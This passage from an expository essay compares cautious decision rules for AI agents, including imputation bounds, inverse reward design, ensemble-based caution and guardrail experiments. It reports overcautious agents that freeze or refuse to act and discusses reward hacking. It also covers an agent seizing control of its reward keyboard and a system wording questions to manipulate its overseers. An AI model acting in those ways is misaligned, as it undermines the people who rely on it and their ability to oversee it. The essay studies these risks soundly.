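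Cohen and Hutter make a related informal argument about an agent that might seize control of its own reward. The agent may be unsure whether its reward reflects how satisfied its operators are or which number someone types on a certain keyboard. An agent that averages over these hypotheses could gain by taking over the keyboard to test which is true. A pessimistic agent that retains both hypotheses expects little reward from this, since the operators would be dissatisfied. Cohen thinks this requires a much lower β than the theorem about unprecedented events does, but he and Hutter don't regard the matter as settled.

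Someone also has to specify what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues would like a system to start from a safety rule in ordinary language and spread its belief over the possible readings, so that it doesn't commit to a wrong one. They leave open how to turn such a rule into something a hypothesis can assign a probability to. The correct reading would then have to stay in the retained set, just as the correct account of the valves must, but ordinary observations of valves provide very little evidence about what the rule's writers meant.

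## What to do when features are missing or unfamiliar

An agent with the true hypothesis may still lack a fact it needs to apply that hypothesis. A *feature* is a measurable property of a situation, such as a valve's temperature, that affects predictions or rewards. The agent may know that a feature matters but have no measurement of it, or have a measurement that may be wrong. It may also meet a feature that never occurred in the data from which it learned its rewards, such as a material that no plant has used before. In that case, the agent wouldn't know how good or bad the result would be even if it measured the feature perfectly.

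### An unread sensor

Suppose the manager's valve has a temperature sensor that nobody has read. She knows from past cases that the sensor reads high for 10% of valves like hers, that 10% of valves with a high reading have seized, and that valves with a low reading never have. The overall chance that her valve has seized is therefore still 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. The chance that it is sticking is 9% whatever the reading.

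| Reading | Chance of ruin | Average for Fast | Average for Careful | Average for Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (probability 0.1) | 10% | −215.4 | 33.1 | 10 |
| Low (0.9) | 0 | 94.6 | 59.1 | 10 |
| Unread | 1% | 63.6 | 56.5 | 10 |

A manager who maximises average reward can account for the sensor at any stage of the calculation. Weighting the first two rows by 0.1 and 0.9 and adding them gives the third row, and she runs Fast.

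Under the restricted max-min rule with a cut-off of 0.05, her choice depends on whether she first averages out the sensor or applies the cut-off to its readings. If she averages first, the seized valve has a probability of 1%, so she ignores it and runs Careful. If she applies the cut-off to the readings first, she keeps the high reading, which has a probability of 10%. Given a high reading, the seized valve also has a probability of 10%, so she keeps that too and stops.

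Averaging before applying the cut-off hides a danger that checking the sensor might reveal. Applying the cut-off at every step makes the rule harsher, as it did with conditional value-at-risk. For example, the rule still counts a one-in-a-million disaster if it requires six readings in a row that each have a probability of 10%.

### Whether to look

A manager who averages should read the sensor. She would then run Careful after a high reading and Fast after a low one, for an average of 0.1 × 33.1 + 0.9 × 94.6 = 88.45. Without the reading she gets 63.6, so it is worth 24.85 points to her. As with the inspection, free information can't lower her average. Grünwald and Halpern (2014) trace this result to the statistician I. J. Good in *When Ignorance is Bliss*.

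A manager who follows the restricted rule may see no reason to read the sensor. After a low reading she would run Careful, which guarantees 50, and after a high one she would stop, which guarantees 10, so before looking she can count on only 10. If she applied the cut-off to the readings first, she was already going to stop and be sure of 10. She would therefore give up nothing to get the reading, even though it would raise her average from 10 to 54.2. If she averaged the sensor out first, she believes that Careful guarantees 50. Looking then seems to lower her guarantee by 40 points, and she would give up points to leave the sensor unread.

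In the earlier warning light example, the manager could be excused because nobody knew what the light was connected to, but here she knows exactly what the reading means. Part of the problem is that the two guarantees aren't comparable, since the guarantee of 50 excludes a 1% chance of ruin while the plan that uses the sensor covers every state. She can correct this by requiring the same coverage with and without the sensor and averaging the guarantees over the readings, much as Kiyani and his co-authors do. If she covers every state, she can guarantee 10 without the sensor and an average of 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 46 with it, so the reading is worth 36 points.

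Some information should be ignored, as in the warning light example. In a similar example from Grünwald and Halpern, a doctor choosing between diagnoses of flu and tuberculosis learns the patient's address but doesn't know which neighbourhoods have higher rates of tuberculosis. They prove that the doctor gets the best worst-case average by ignoring the address and using the overall rates. They also show that a doctor who starts from a standard "noninformative" prior and learns from only a few patients can do worse than one who ignores addresses.

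### Readings that may be wrong

A faulty reading is a less serious problem, as long as the manager knows how often the sensor is wrong. Suppose the sensor is wrong equally often for hot and cool valves.

| How often the sensor is right | Chance of ruin after a high reading | Restricted choice after a high reading | Highest average with the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 10% | Stop | 88.45 |
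| 95% | 6.8% | Stop | 85.6 |
| 85% | 3.9% | Careful | 79.9 |
| 50% | 1% | Careful | 63.6 |

For a manager who averages, a sensor that is wrong 15% of the time keeps about two thirds of its value. Under the restricted rule, a high reading from this sensor makes the chance of a seized valve almost four times what it was before, but the chance is still below the cut-off, so the manager runs the plant. She could therefore avoid having to act on an inconvenient alarm by fitting a less accurate sensor.

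Someone has to compare readings with true temperatures to find the error rate. If the manager has only a range for that rate, each value in the range gives a different posterior, and she can apply Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule to the whole set of posteriors.

### Why the reading is missing

So far, the fact that a value is missing has carried no information. In *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, De Cooman and Zaffalon show how much a conclusion can depend on why data is missing. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, a test detects it without error, and one patient's result is missing. The probability that this patient is healthy is 99% only if positive and negative results are equally likely to go missing, in which case statisticians call the data *missing at random*. If only positive results go missing, the patient is certainly ill.

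In the plant, heat might damage the sensor. If the sensor fails 1.3 times as often on hot valves as on cool ones, a missing reading raises the chance that the valve is hot from 10% to 12.6%, which is enough to make Careful better than Fast on average. If it fails nine times as often on hot valves, the chance of a seized valve reaches 5%, and even the manager who averages over the sensor's readings first has to take that possibility into account and stop.

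When nobody knows why a value is missing, De Cooman and Zaffalon recommend a *conservative updating rule*. The agent accepts only conclusions that hold for every value the feature could have had. Careful has a higher average than Stop whether the reading would have been high or low, so the manager can rule out stopping. Fast is better than Careful only if the reading would have been low, so the rule leaves her undecided between them. If she has to choose, she can compare their lowest averages, which are −215.4 for Fast and 33.1 for Careful.

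The rule's drawback is that she has to disregard the fact that only 10% of valves give a high reading. In the medical example, the probability of disease could be anything from 0 to 1 once the result is missing. The advantage is that learning later why readings go missing can narrow her options but never bring back one she has ruled out.

The same reasoning gives an unusual answer to the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car, and the host opens another door to show a goat. If the contestant knows nothing about the host's habits, switching to the remaining door could win with any probability from a half to one, so it can't be worse than staying but may be no better. The usual answer, that switching wins two times out of three, assumes the host chooses at random when both of the other doors hide goats.

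An agent can be less suspicious of some missing features than others. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) combines ordinary updating for features known to be missing at random with worst-case treatment of the others. If a feature's absence is itself a direct sign of trouble, *Updating with incomplete observations* (2014) advises treating "missing" as one more value of the feature. If her records include enough valves with silent sensors, the manager would then look up how often those valves turned out to be seized.

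### Bounds instead of invented data

Values can also be missing from the records used to estimate the probabilities. The usual remedy is *imputation*, which fills each gap with a value drawn from similar cases where it was observed. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object that imputation nearly always assumes the data are missing at random, often with no good reason. Wages are a standard counterexample. People tend to work only if the pay offered is high enough for them, so the wages economists observe are not typical of the wages everyone could earn.

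They prefer to start by working out what the data show with no assumption about the missing part. For any outcome between 0 and 1, the population average must lie between

(observed average) × (share observed)

and that same figure plus the share missing. The lower end supposes that every missing value is 0, and the upper end that every one is 1. In a poll from May 2024, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people approached had responded. The poll alone therefore showed only that his support was between 0.7% and 99.4%. A larger poll with the same response rate would leave the range just as wide.

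The range is much narrower when few values are missing, but it can still affect a decision. Suppose the company replaced 1,000 old valves, opened 980 of them, and scrapped the other 20 unopened. Of the valves it opened, 1% had seized. If the manager uses imputation, she estimates an overall rate of 1% and runs Fast. The bounds are 0.98% and 2.98%, on either side of the 1.25% switching point, so she runs Careful if she guards against the upper bound.

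Between these extremes, she can limit how different the missing cases are likely to be. If she has grounds to believe that no more than 11% of the scrapped valves had seized, the upper bound falls to 1.2%, and she can run Fast. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve less trust, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." Tracking down a few of the scrapped valves would help her more than opening another thousand old ones and again scrapping 2% unseen. Once she has chosen bounds, she still needs a decision rule, such as minimax regret.

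Some statisticians argue that missing values do no harm if the records include enough other features of each case. Dominitz and Manski reply that this isn't guaranteed, since data that are missing at random given a few features may not be missing at random given more. They found that most published machine-learning methods impute missing values, and they doubt that current AI systems will be better than people at finding credible assumptions. Their forecast about AI is less well supported than the bounds. Reasoning alone cannot recover a missing value from the same data, but a system that can search archives or plan a follow-up study could supply the different kind of data they ask for.

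### Lava that the designer never thought of

Bounds work because the manager knows the worst that a missing value could be, but when a feature is unfamiliar, she doesn't know how its value would affect her reward.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gave an early and clear account of this problem. In its example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps with dirt and grass. Later the robot comes across lava, which Alice never thought about, and it may drive straight in if it follows her function literally.

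Their proposal is to treat the function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. In the model, the reward for a route is w·φ, where φ lists the route's features (such as the number of squares of each terrain) and w gives the weight on each feature. The posterior for the true weights is

p(w | Alice's function) ∝ p(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here φ̃ is the average features a robot following Alice's function would collect on the test maps, and β reflects how good she is at writing reward functions. Z(w) corrects for how well other functions would have done on those maps. Weights are therefore probable if her function leads to good behaviour *on the maps she had in mind*. Since those maps had no lava, her function provides no evidence about the weight on lava, which keeps its prior.

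Suppose the robot draws five possible weights for lava, and the way round it costs 2 points in extra steps.

| Weight on lava | −10 | −5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | −10 | −5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Detour | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

A robot that averages over the possible weights drives across the lava. Averaging is the same as planning with the mean weight, so the robot's uncertainty doesn't affect its route. A robot that plans for the worst weight takes the detour. The prior is arguably at fault, since the averaging robot would also take the detour if the mean weight were below −2. But someone would then have to decide in advance how bad unfamiliar things are on average, which is the judgement Alice failed to make about lava.

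### Which worst case, and compared with what

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two versions of the worst case. The robot can find the single set of weights that is worst for the whole route, or it can pick the worst weights separately at each step. Suppose a route has one step of lava and one of ice, and the robot has drawn two sets of weights. In the first set, lava is worth −10 and ice 2. In the second, lava is worth 2 and ice −10. The route scores −8 by the first method, because both sets give that total, and −20 by the second, because lava and ice each count as −10.

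The step-by-step version was much more robust in their tests. They suspect this is because the robot works from a limited sample of weights. To judge a whole route properly, it needs a single draw that rates every unfamiliar terrain as bad, while the step-by-step version can use a different draw for each terrain.

Planning for the worst also requires a reference point, which averaging does not. Suppose a programmer codes lava as 0 and all other ground as −1, instead of 1 and 0. The difference in score between the two routes stays the same for every weight, so a robot that averages makes the same choice as before. But crossing the lava now scores 0 whatever the weight, while the detour scores anything from 8 down to −12, so the cautious robot drives into the lava.

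The solution is to subtract a benchmark c(w) for each set of weights, so that the robot

chooses the route that maximises: the minimum, over the sampled w, of w·φ − c(w)

One benchmark is the reward at the starting square, which makes the robot stay where it is when it is very unsure. Another is the reward for the average features from the test maps, which draws it towards familiar surroundings. The last compares each route with all the routes available under the same weights, and so resembles minimax regret. The test-map benchmark did best, probably because the new maps were so similar to the test maps that the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the best benchmark to depend on the situation.

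In the main experiment, the test maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the new maps were 5% lava. The researchers counted how often the robot entered lava. When the cautious robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, it reliably avoided lava. It also headed for a target that registered as one on both sensors, rather than a square that registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other.

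A harder version had no indicator for lava, only 50 raw measurements of each square. When Alice's reward function used these measurements directly, the results were almost as good. When it used the output of a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, every method did much worse, because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as target. Caution about rewards can't help much once an earlier stage of the system has labelled something unfamiliar as familiar. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. If the robot's only information about each terrain were its colour values, probably no weighting of them would match what Alice wants.

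### Learning caution from disagreement

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) wanted agents to learn for themselves which actions are cautious. They trained 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards, using the same familiar examples but giving each network different starting values and a different order of examples. Such networks make similar predictions for cases like those in training, but their predictions tend to differ for new cases, so the spread among the networks serves as a rough posterior over reward functions.

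The agent then applies a *k-of-N* rule. In each round it draws N networks, finds the k under which its current policy does worst, and shifts the policy towards actions that improve its average result on those k. When k equals N, the agent maximises average reward. For large N, the rule approximates conditional value-at-risk over the worst k/N of cases, so 1-of-20 is close to planning for the worst 5%.

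In the first task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and earns 1 for naming it correctly and 0 otherwise. It can also choose an eleventh action, "help", which always earns 0.25. After training, it sees pictures of clothes or letters instead. Suppose that, for a picture of a shoe, three networks predict rewards of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 for calling it a 7. The average is 0.33, so an agent that uses the average answers 7, while one that uses the worst prediction chooses "help".

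The networks make similar predictions about "help" because, as Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain, training usually favours small weights. When an action has a constant reward, the weights that connect it to the picture shrink towards zero and only the constant is left, so nobody has to tell the agent that the action is safe.

When the agent planned for one picture at a time, the 1-of-20 version asked for help with 89% of the clothes and 68% of the letters, compared with about 2% and 1% for the averaging baseline. It asked for help with less than 2% of the familiar digits. All the agents named at least 96.9% of the digits correctly.

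The results were much weaker when the agent had to find one policy for all the new pictures. The 1-of-20 agent then asked for help with at most 29% of the clothes and 6% of the letters. In this version, the worst networks are chosen by their average over thousands of pictures, so they may not be the worst for any particular shoe. The robot in the lava experiments did worse when it judged whole routes at once, for a similar reason.

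The other tasks had no action that was always safe. In one, naming digit *a* correctly earned *a* + 1 and naming it wrongly earned −(*a* + 2)/9, so larger digits were riskier, though a random guess earned the same on average whichever digit was named. When shown clothes instead of digits, the more cautious agents chose smaller digits. In another task, asking for help earned 1/20 when a signal showed that help was available and −11/9 when it wasn't. The cautious agents asked often when help was available and never when it wasn't.

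The last task was a simple driving simulation. In training, obstacles appeared only beside the road, and the car lost points for hitting them. When obstacles appeared on the road, the averaging agents still drove at nearly full speed. The cautious agents slowed down and hit fewer obstacles, because some of the networks had generalised from collisions beside the road to collisions on it.

The networks also needed experience to learn caution. When the researchers added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on 1% of the digits, the k-of-N rule produced no extra caution, because the networks hadn't yet learned that asking for help always gives about the same reward. With 10% of the digits, the rule increased caution even more than it did with all of them. An agent with very little experience may therefore be the least cautious.

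These tests are small, and the method assumes that the agent knows exactly what its actions will do and is unsure only of the rewards. It also depends on the networks' estimates differing, so if all 2,000 networks make the same mistake about something new, even the lowest reward estimate gives no warning.

### When everything new looks dangerous

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid "a giant pot of gold" as readily as lava. In the table of lava weights, the robot gives up a possible 10 points to avoid a possible loss of 10. An agent in a changing world constantly meets new things, and if it treats them all as threats, it may end up doing nothing.

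Some recent work avoids the difficulty by assumption. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies language models that draft several answers and submit the one that a learned reward model scores highest. This method can select answers that score well only because of the reward model's errors. The paper's theoretical analysis assumes that the true reward depends only on familiar features, so the reward model errs only about unfamiliar ones. Penalising novelty then loses nothing, because unfamiliar features cannot make an answer better.

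The blog post *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* considers an AI that builds plans from many parts, each with its own predicted reward. The AI could score a plan by its best part, its average or its worst part, with a continuous range of rules in between. If it scores by the worst part, a single bad part can rule out the whole plan. The post adds that doing nothing must always remain acceptable, and that a badly set threshold could stop the system from acting at all. In the comments, its author agrees that freezing forever is a bad strategy for people and would eventually be one for AIs.

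Asking is a better response than freezing. In the lava example, a robot that could ask Alice for the weight would take the detour if the answer was −10 or −5 and drive across otherwise. Its average score would be 2.2, compared with 0 for a robot that plans for the average but can't ask. But a robot that plans for the worst gains nothing from asking by its own standard, because after the worst answer it would still take the detour and score −2. It undervalues information in the same way as the manager who saw no point in reading her sensor. Designers therefore can't rely on a cautious planner to ask good questions on its own.

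In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) separates planning from learning about unfamiliar features. The robot plans for the worst, but it also asks a human a fixed number of questions about each new batch of environments to learn how to treat features it hasn't seen before. Liampas reports that the method adapted quickly and learned more accurately than earlier versions. Cohen and Hutter's agent likewise uses a separate test to decide when to defer to its mentor.

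Human feedback can correct excessive fear as well as excessive confidence. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests a method designed for reward functions that are too optimistic. In one test, the researchers gave it a function that penalised three of the nine kinds of state containing tomatoes, though the agent should have valued all nine. The method still repaired the function better than its rivals. But people can only correct a fear if they understand the new situation and have time to answer. A system that can predict their answers might also word its questions to get the answers that are easiest for it to satisfy.

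When there is no time to ask, the agent needs a default. Instead of doing nothing, it can stay close to a policy that people already trust. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) does this for language models, by choosing the policy that maximises

(worst-case reward over an ensemble) − β × (distance from the reference policy)

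The model can then keep giving ordinary answers when the ensemble disagrees. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also relies on a reference policy while guarding against every reward function that has a given correlation with the one the designers wrote. According to the paper, someone has to supply that correlation in advance, and the method will perform poorly if the features are badly chosen. A default also has to suit the new situation, since braking for an unknown object is sensible on a quiet street but dangerous on a motorway.

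The most ambitious response is *concept extrapolation*, which means working out what an old concept should mean in a new case. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the failure this is meant to prevent, in which a system learns from a correct specification, performs well in training, and then competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting. For instance, an agent trained on levels of the video game CoinRun where the coin is always at the right-hand end may learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin.

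An agent that extrapolates concepts first looks for several goals that fit its training equally well, such as "get the coin" and "run right". It then watches for situations in which they conflict. Suppose an automatic controller has learned to run a plant "safely", and in all its training data the vessel was sound whenever the pressure reading was normal. "Safely" could then mean keeping the reading normal or keeping the vessel sound. If the plant switches to a corrosive material, the reading may stay normal while the vessel weakens. A controller that has kept both meanings can detect the conflict, and then ask which one matters or act in a way that satisfies both. It can ignore a new paint colour on the vessel, because that doesn't make the two meanings conflict.

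This caution is more selective than fear of everything new, but there is little evidence yet that it works widely. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that its concept-extrapolation algorithm succeeded in one test environment and states the hope that it will solve many similar problems. The agent also has to think of the right alternative meanings. If the controller has never considered that a reading could be normal when the vessel is unsound, it will not notice a conflict.

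## How to set the prudence parameter, and what caution costs

A manager who adopts a cautious rule still has to set its prudence parameter. Under the restricted max-min rule, a cut-off of 0.05 leads her to run Careful, while 0.01 leads to Stop and 0.10 to Fast. Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, observe that people usually set such parameters by convention, for instance at 95%. They may then get too little protection, or give up gains for protection they don't need.

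### Letting the stakes decide

It seems natural to lower the cut-off as the possible loss grows. A manager might ignore a 1% chance of a spoiled batch but not a 1% chance of an explosion.

With only two actions and two states, this idea can lead straight back to the expected-reward rule. Suppose a bold action earns G more than a cautious one if all is well, and L less in the ruinous state. Averaging favours the bold action if the probability of ruin is below

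G / (G + L)

If the manager uses this figure as her cut-off, restricted max-min always gives the same answer as averaging, because she drops the ruinous state exactly when the bold option has the higher average and guards against it otherwise. For example, Fast earns 40 more than Careful if the valve is sound and 2,800 less if it is seized, so if those were the only two possible states, her cut-off would be 1.4%.

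With three actions, the rules can lead to different choices. The same formula gives a cut-off of 19% for choosing between Careful and Stop, so no single cut-off works for both comparisons. The manager stops if she keeps both states and runs Fast if she drops the ruinous one, so she never runs Careful. A manager who averaged over the states would run Careful whenever the chance of a seized valve was between 1.4% and 19%.

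A cut-off that falls as the stakes rise makes the rule vulnerable to Pascal's mugging again. Suppose the manager keeps any state whose probability, multiplied by its largest possible loss, is at least 1 point. A one-in-a-billion state in which running the plant at either speed would lose a billion points passes this test. A manager who maximised average reward would lower Fast's score by 1 point, to 62.6, and still choose it. But once the state is retained, its low probability has no effect on restricted max-min, so a manager using that rule stops the plant. She gives up 52.6 points of average reward to avoid an expected loss of 1 point. A floor under the cut-off would prevent this, but she would have to defend the floor against the usual objections to any cut-off.

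Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, instead proposes that the larger the stakes, the more confidence an agent needs in a probability judgement before relying on it. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, gives the example of two patients who each have a 2/3 chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. All the tests support that figure for one patient, while for the other the evidence is contradictory and 2/3 is only the doctor's best guess. A doctor who decides by averaging must treat them alike, but Hill thinks it reasonable to be more careful with the second patient.

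Hill represents confidence with a series of sets of probability distributions, each inside the next. He compares them to a scientific community, with a few leading scientists at the centre, then all full professors, then all active researchers. A claim that everyone accepts deserves more confidence than one that only the leaders accept. In the plant, the manager might put the chance of a seized valve between 0.9% and 1.1% with low confidence, between 0.5% and 2% with more, and between 0.1% and 20% with enough confidence for almost any decision. If she maximises the lowest average reward, she chooses Fast with the first range, Careful with the second and Stop with the third.

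This still differs from the expected-reward rule. Suppose the table describes a pilot plant, and a full-size plant has the same table with every reward multiplied by a thousand. A manager who maximizes average reward runs both plants Fast, because the multiplication doesn't change which option has the highest average. Under Hill's approach, a manager could use the narrow range for the pilot plant and a wider one for the full-size plant. However, someone still has to decide how much confidence each level of stakes requires, which Hill represents with a "cautiousness coefficient".

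*Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) applies the idea to estimates of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had high confidence that the figure is almost certainly above 1.5°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely below 5°C. A government might rely on both limits for a minor project, but it might not rely on the upper one for a decision that would be disastrous if warming exceeded 5°C.

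### Solving a guarantee for the number

Another method is to choose an acceptable chance of failure and work backwards. Cohen and Hutter proved that their pessimistic agent causes a given unprecedented event with a probability of at most (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ)), where 1 − β is the share of the posterior that the agent may ignore. Suppose its designers accept a 1% chance, the true world-model has a prior w(μ) of 0.01, and the twin in which the event ends all reward has a thousandth of that prior, so that c_E is 0.001. Then

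1 − β = 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0000001

The agent may ignore only one ten-millionth of its posterior. With the same priors, the bound on the probability for a "95% pessimistic" agent is 5,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

A period under the mentor's control would help somewhat. If it raised the true world-model's weight to a half, the agent could ignore one part in 200,000. The 1% limit covers all events whose twins have at least a thousandth of the true world-model's prior, however many such events there are, because the protection can fail only if the true world-model's posterior falls too low. But an event that takes a more complicated test to detect may have a less probable twin, and the agent could then ignore even less.

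A prior of 0.01 is also generous. If the prior halves with each extra bit needed to describe a world-model, a true world-model that takes 100 bits has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰. With the other figures unchanged, the agent could then ignore only about 10⁻³⁵ of its posterior.

In Bengio and colleagues' guardrail, the parameter α must be below the accepted chance of failure multiplied by the prior probability of the true hypothesis. If there are 1,024 equally likely hypotheses and the accepted chance of failure is 5%, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

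An agent this cautious may be unable to act. Cohen and Hutter's agent can then defer to its mentor, but a guardrail without a mentor may forbid every action.

### Ten arms and an explosion

Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features, which the program turns on or off at random at the start of an episode and shows to the agent. A hidden list determines which features score. Pulling an arm earns one point for each scoring feature that is on, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely, and each pull gives the agent evidence about which list is the true one.

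An episode lasts at most 25 pulls, but if a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is the average expected reward of the best arm, about 4.1, so the best arms are often the most dangerous.

The agent chooses arms at random but favours those with higher expected rewards. Before each pull, a guardrail estimates the chance that each arm will cause an explosion and blocks any arm whose estimate is above a limit C. If it blocks all ten arms, the episode ends. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails.

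| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Explosions and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Retained set | Highest estimate among the hypotheses that α keeps | Depends strongly on α |
| Highest product | Estimate from the hypothesis with the highest posterior × harm | About as cautious as the retained set with a low α |
| Average | Average over the whole posterior | No explosions at a low C, frequent ones at a higher C; usually less reward than with the true hypothesis |
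| "Cheating" | Estimate from the true hypothesis | Almost no explosions at a low C, many at C = 0.1 |

With α close to 0, the retained set contained so many hypotheses that the guardrail rejected almost every arm. Explosions were few, but the agent earned little, even at higher values of C. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. The extra risk raised the reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 very high values of α lowered it because explosions cut so many episodes short. With middle values of α, the results were similar to those of the averaging guardrail, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

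An α of 0.00005 would be severe under the experiment's rules. Before the first pull, the guardrail would keep all 1,024 lists, including the one on which every feature adds to the reward. Even at C = 0.1, it would then permit only arms with at most two features on. In about 57% of episodes no arm qualifies, so the guardrail would end the episode before the agent acts.

C is a prudence parameter too, and it applies to each pull separately. An agent that takes a 10% risk on every pull has a 93% chance of an explosion within 25 pulls, which is why even knowing the true hypothesis gave little protection at C = 0.1. To keep the risk for the whole episode below 5%, C would have to be about 0.002.

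The researchers also checked how often the retained-set guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true chance of harm. Their theorem guarantees this in at least a fraction 1 − 1,024α of cases, so it guarantees nothing once α is above about 0.001. In practice, the estimates were high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees. But when an arm's true chance of harm was 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it. Its high overall success rate came from safer arms, where an accurate estimate mattered less.

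The agent's prior exactly matched the way the program drew the hidden lists, which would seldom happen outside a simulation. This gave the averaging guardrail an advantage, because the agent's posterior was as accurate as the evidence allowed. The experiment therefore measures the downside of caution better than its benefit, since guarding against unlikely hypotheses should help most when the prior is wrong.

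### Calibrating on past cases

A company with good records can check how each setting would have performed. Zhou and Zhu start with a series of retained sets, from small to large. For each set, they calculate how often the true state fell outside it and how far the max-min action fell short of the best action in hindsight. To allow for the next case being the worst possible one, they replace each past average with at most

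(n × past average + B) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of past cases and B is the largest possible loss. Suppose the company has records of 1,000 valves that passed inspection, of which 900 were sound, 90 were sticking and 10 had seized.

| States kept | Choice | Missed cases | With correction | Average regret | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Fast | 10% | 10.1% | 31.0 | 34.0 |
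| Benign, faulty | Careful | 1% | 1.1% | 38.1 | 41.1 |
| All three | Stop | 0% | 0.1% | 84.6 | 87.5 |

In these figures, guarding against sticking valves reduces missed cases by 9 percentage points and adds 7.1 points of regret. Guarding against seized valves as well reduces missed cases by only one more percentage point and adds 46.5 points of regret. This trade-off varies between problems, as the X-ray and film tests by Kiyani and colleagues showed.

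The correction also shows why it is hard to calibrate for rare catastrophes from past cases. In the table, it adds about 3 points of regret. If a burst vessel were a thousand times as bad, the correction would add about 3,000 points, far more than any difference between the actions. The company would then need about three million past cases to bring the correction down to 1 point. Similarly, to certify that a set misses the truth at most one time in ten million, the company would need about ten million cases without a miss.

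The records may not contain the catastrophe. If 1% of valves seize, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 100 includes no seized valve. When the largest possible loss is unknown, Zhou and Zhu suggest deriving it from other knowledge or approximating it by the largest loss in the sample. But if the sample has no seized valve, that approximation would give a largest regret from running Fast of 10 instead of 3,010.

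Safety engineers might prefer a guarantee for the dangerous cases alone, for example that the set includes the ruinous state for 95% of seized valves. By the formula above, this guarantee would require records of at least 19 seized valves, so the company would have to open about 1,900 valves to find enough. Kiyani and colleagues leave guarantees of this kind, which hold separately for each true condition, to future work.

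Choosing a setting after looking at the results is also a problem, because the setting may look best only by chance. Zhou and Zhu therefore hold back part of the records and use them to recalculate the figures for the chosen setting. This restores the guarantee but leaves fewer cases for comparing settings, a serious drawback if the records contain only a few disasters. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble past ones. It holds on average over the possible sets of records, so the figures from any one set can still be too low.

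### Reporting the range that makes no difference

If nobody can justify a single number, the manager can report all the numbers that lead to the same action. For the original table, Careful is the choice over these ranges:

| Rule | Parameter | Values that lead to Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted max-min | Probability cut-off | Above 0.01, up to 0.09 |
| Restricted max-min, most probable states first | Share of the posterior covered | Above 90%, up to 99% |
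| Weighing average against worst reward | Weight on the average | 0.819 to 0.997 |
| Conditional value-at-risk | Worst fraction of cases | 6.25% to about 82% |

Colleagues who prefer different rules can agree to run Careful if their parameter values all fall within these ranges. They need to resolve their disagreement about the rules only if one of them wants a value outside the ranges.

The ranges are hard to compare. A range from 0.01 to 0.09 spans a ninefold increase in the cut-off but only 8% of the scale from 0 to 1, so a report should give the end points instead of calling a range wide or narrow. The ranges also depend on the probabilities in the table. If the chance of a seized valve were 5%, only cut-offs between 0.05 and 0.09 would lead to Careful. A range also offers no protection against a state that nobody listed.

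### Between Bayesian and frequentist inference

Statisticians face a similar choice when they have a prior but don't fully trust it. They can combine it with the data, as Bayesians do, or use frequentist methods such as confidence intervals and p-values, which work without a prior and have known error rates whatever the truth is. Bickel (2012), in *Controlling the degree of caution in statistical inference*, treats the two approaches as opposite attitudes towards an uncertain prior and uses a degree of caution κ to move between them, from 0 (fully Bayesian) to 1 (fully cautious).

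Bickel first considers a form of Ellsberg's rule in which κ is the weight on the worst expected loss. Bickel objects that the rule often gives no usable answer when the unknown quantity has no limits, because the worst expected loss is then infinite for every action. Bickel also objects that full caution doesn't always lead to a frequentist method.

In Bickel's own method, κ determines how far a statistician may move from the Bayesian posterior towards a frequentist benchmark. When testing a hypothesis, the benchmark is the p-value, which is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the hypothesis is true. Let π be the working posterior probability of the hypothesis, and m the lowest posterior probability that any plausible prior would give it. The method uses the probability closest to the p-value within the range from

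κm + (1 − κ)π to κ + (1 − κ)π

Suppose the hypothesis is that a new type of relief valve is no better than the old one. If π is 0.5, m is 0.2 and the p-value is 0.3, the method gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.5 when κ is 0, 0.35 when κ is 0.5, and 0.3 when κ is 2/3 or more. Many statisticians would object to reading a p-value as the probability of a hypothesis, although Bickel defends doing so.

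In this example, greater caution makes the manager *more* willing to trust the new valve, because the probability that the valve is no better falls from 50% to 30%. Bickel's κ measures reluctance to rely on a prior, not reluctance to risk ruin. A company that wants protection against burst vessels needs to set a separate parameter for that.

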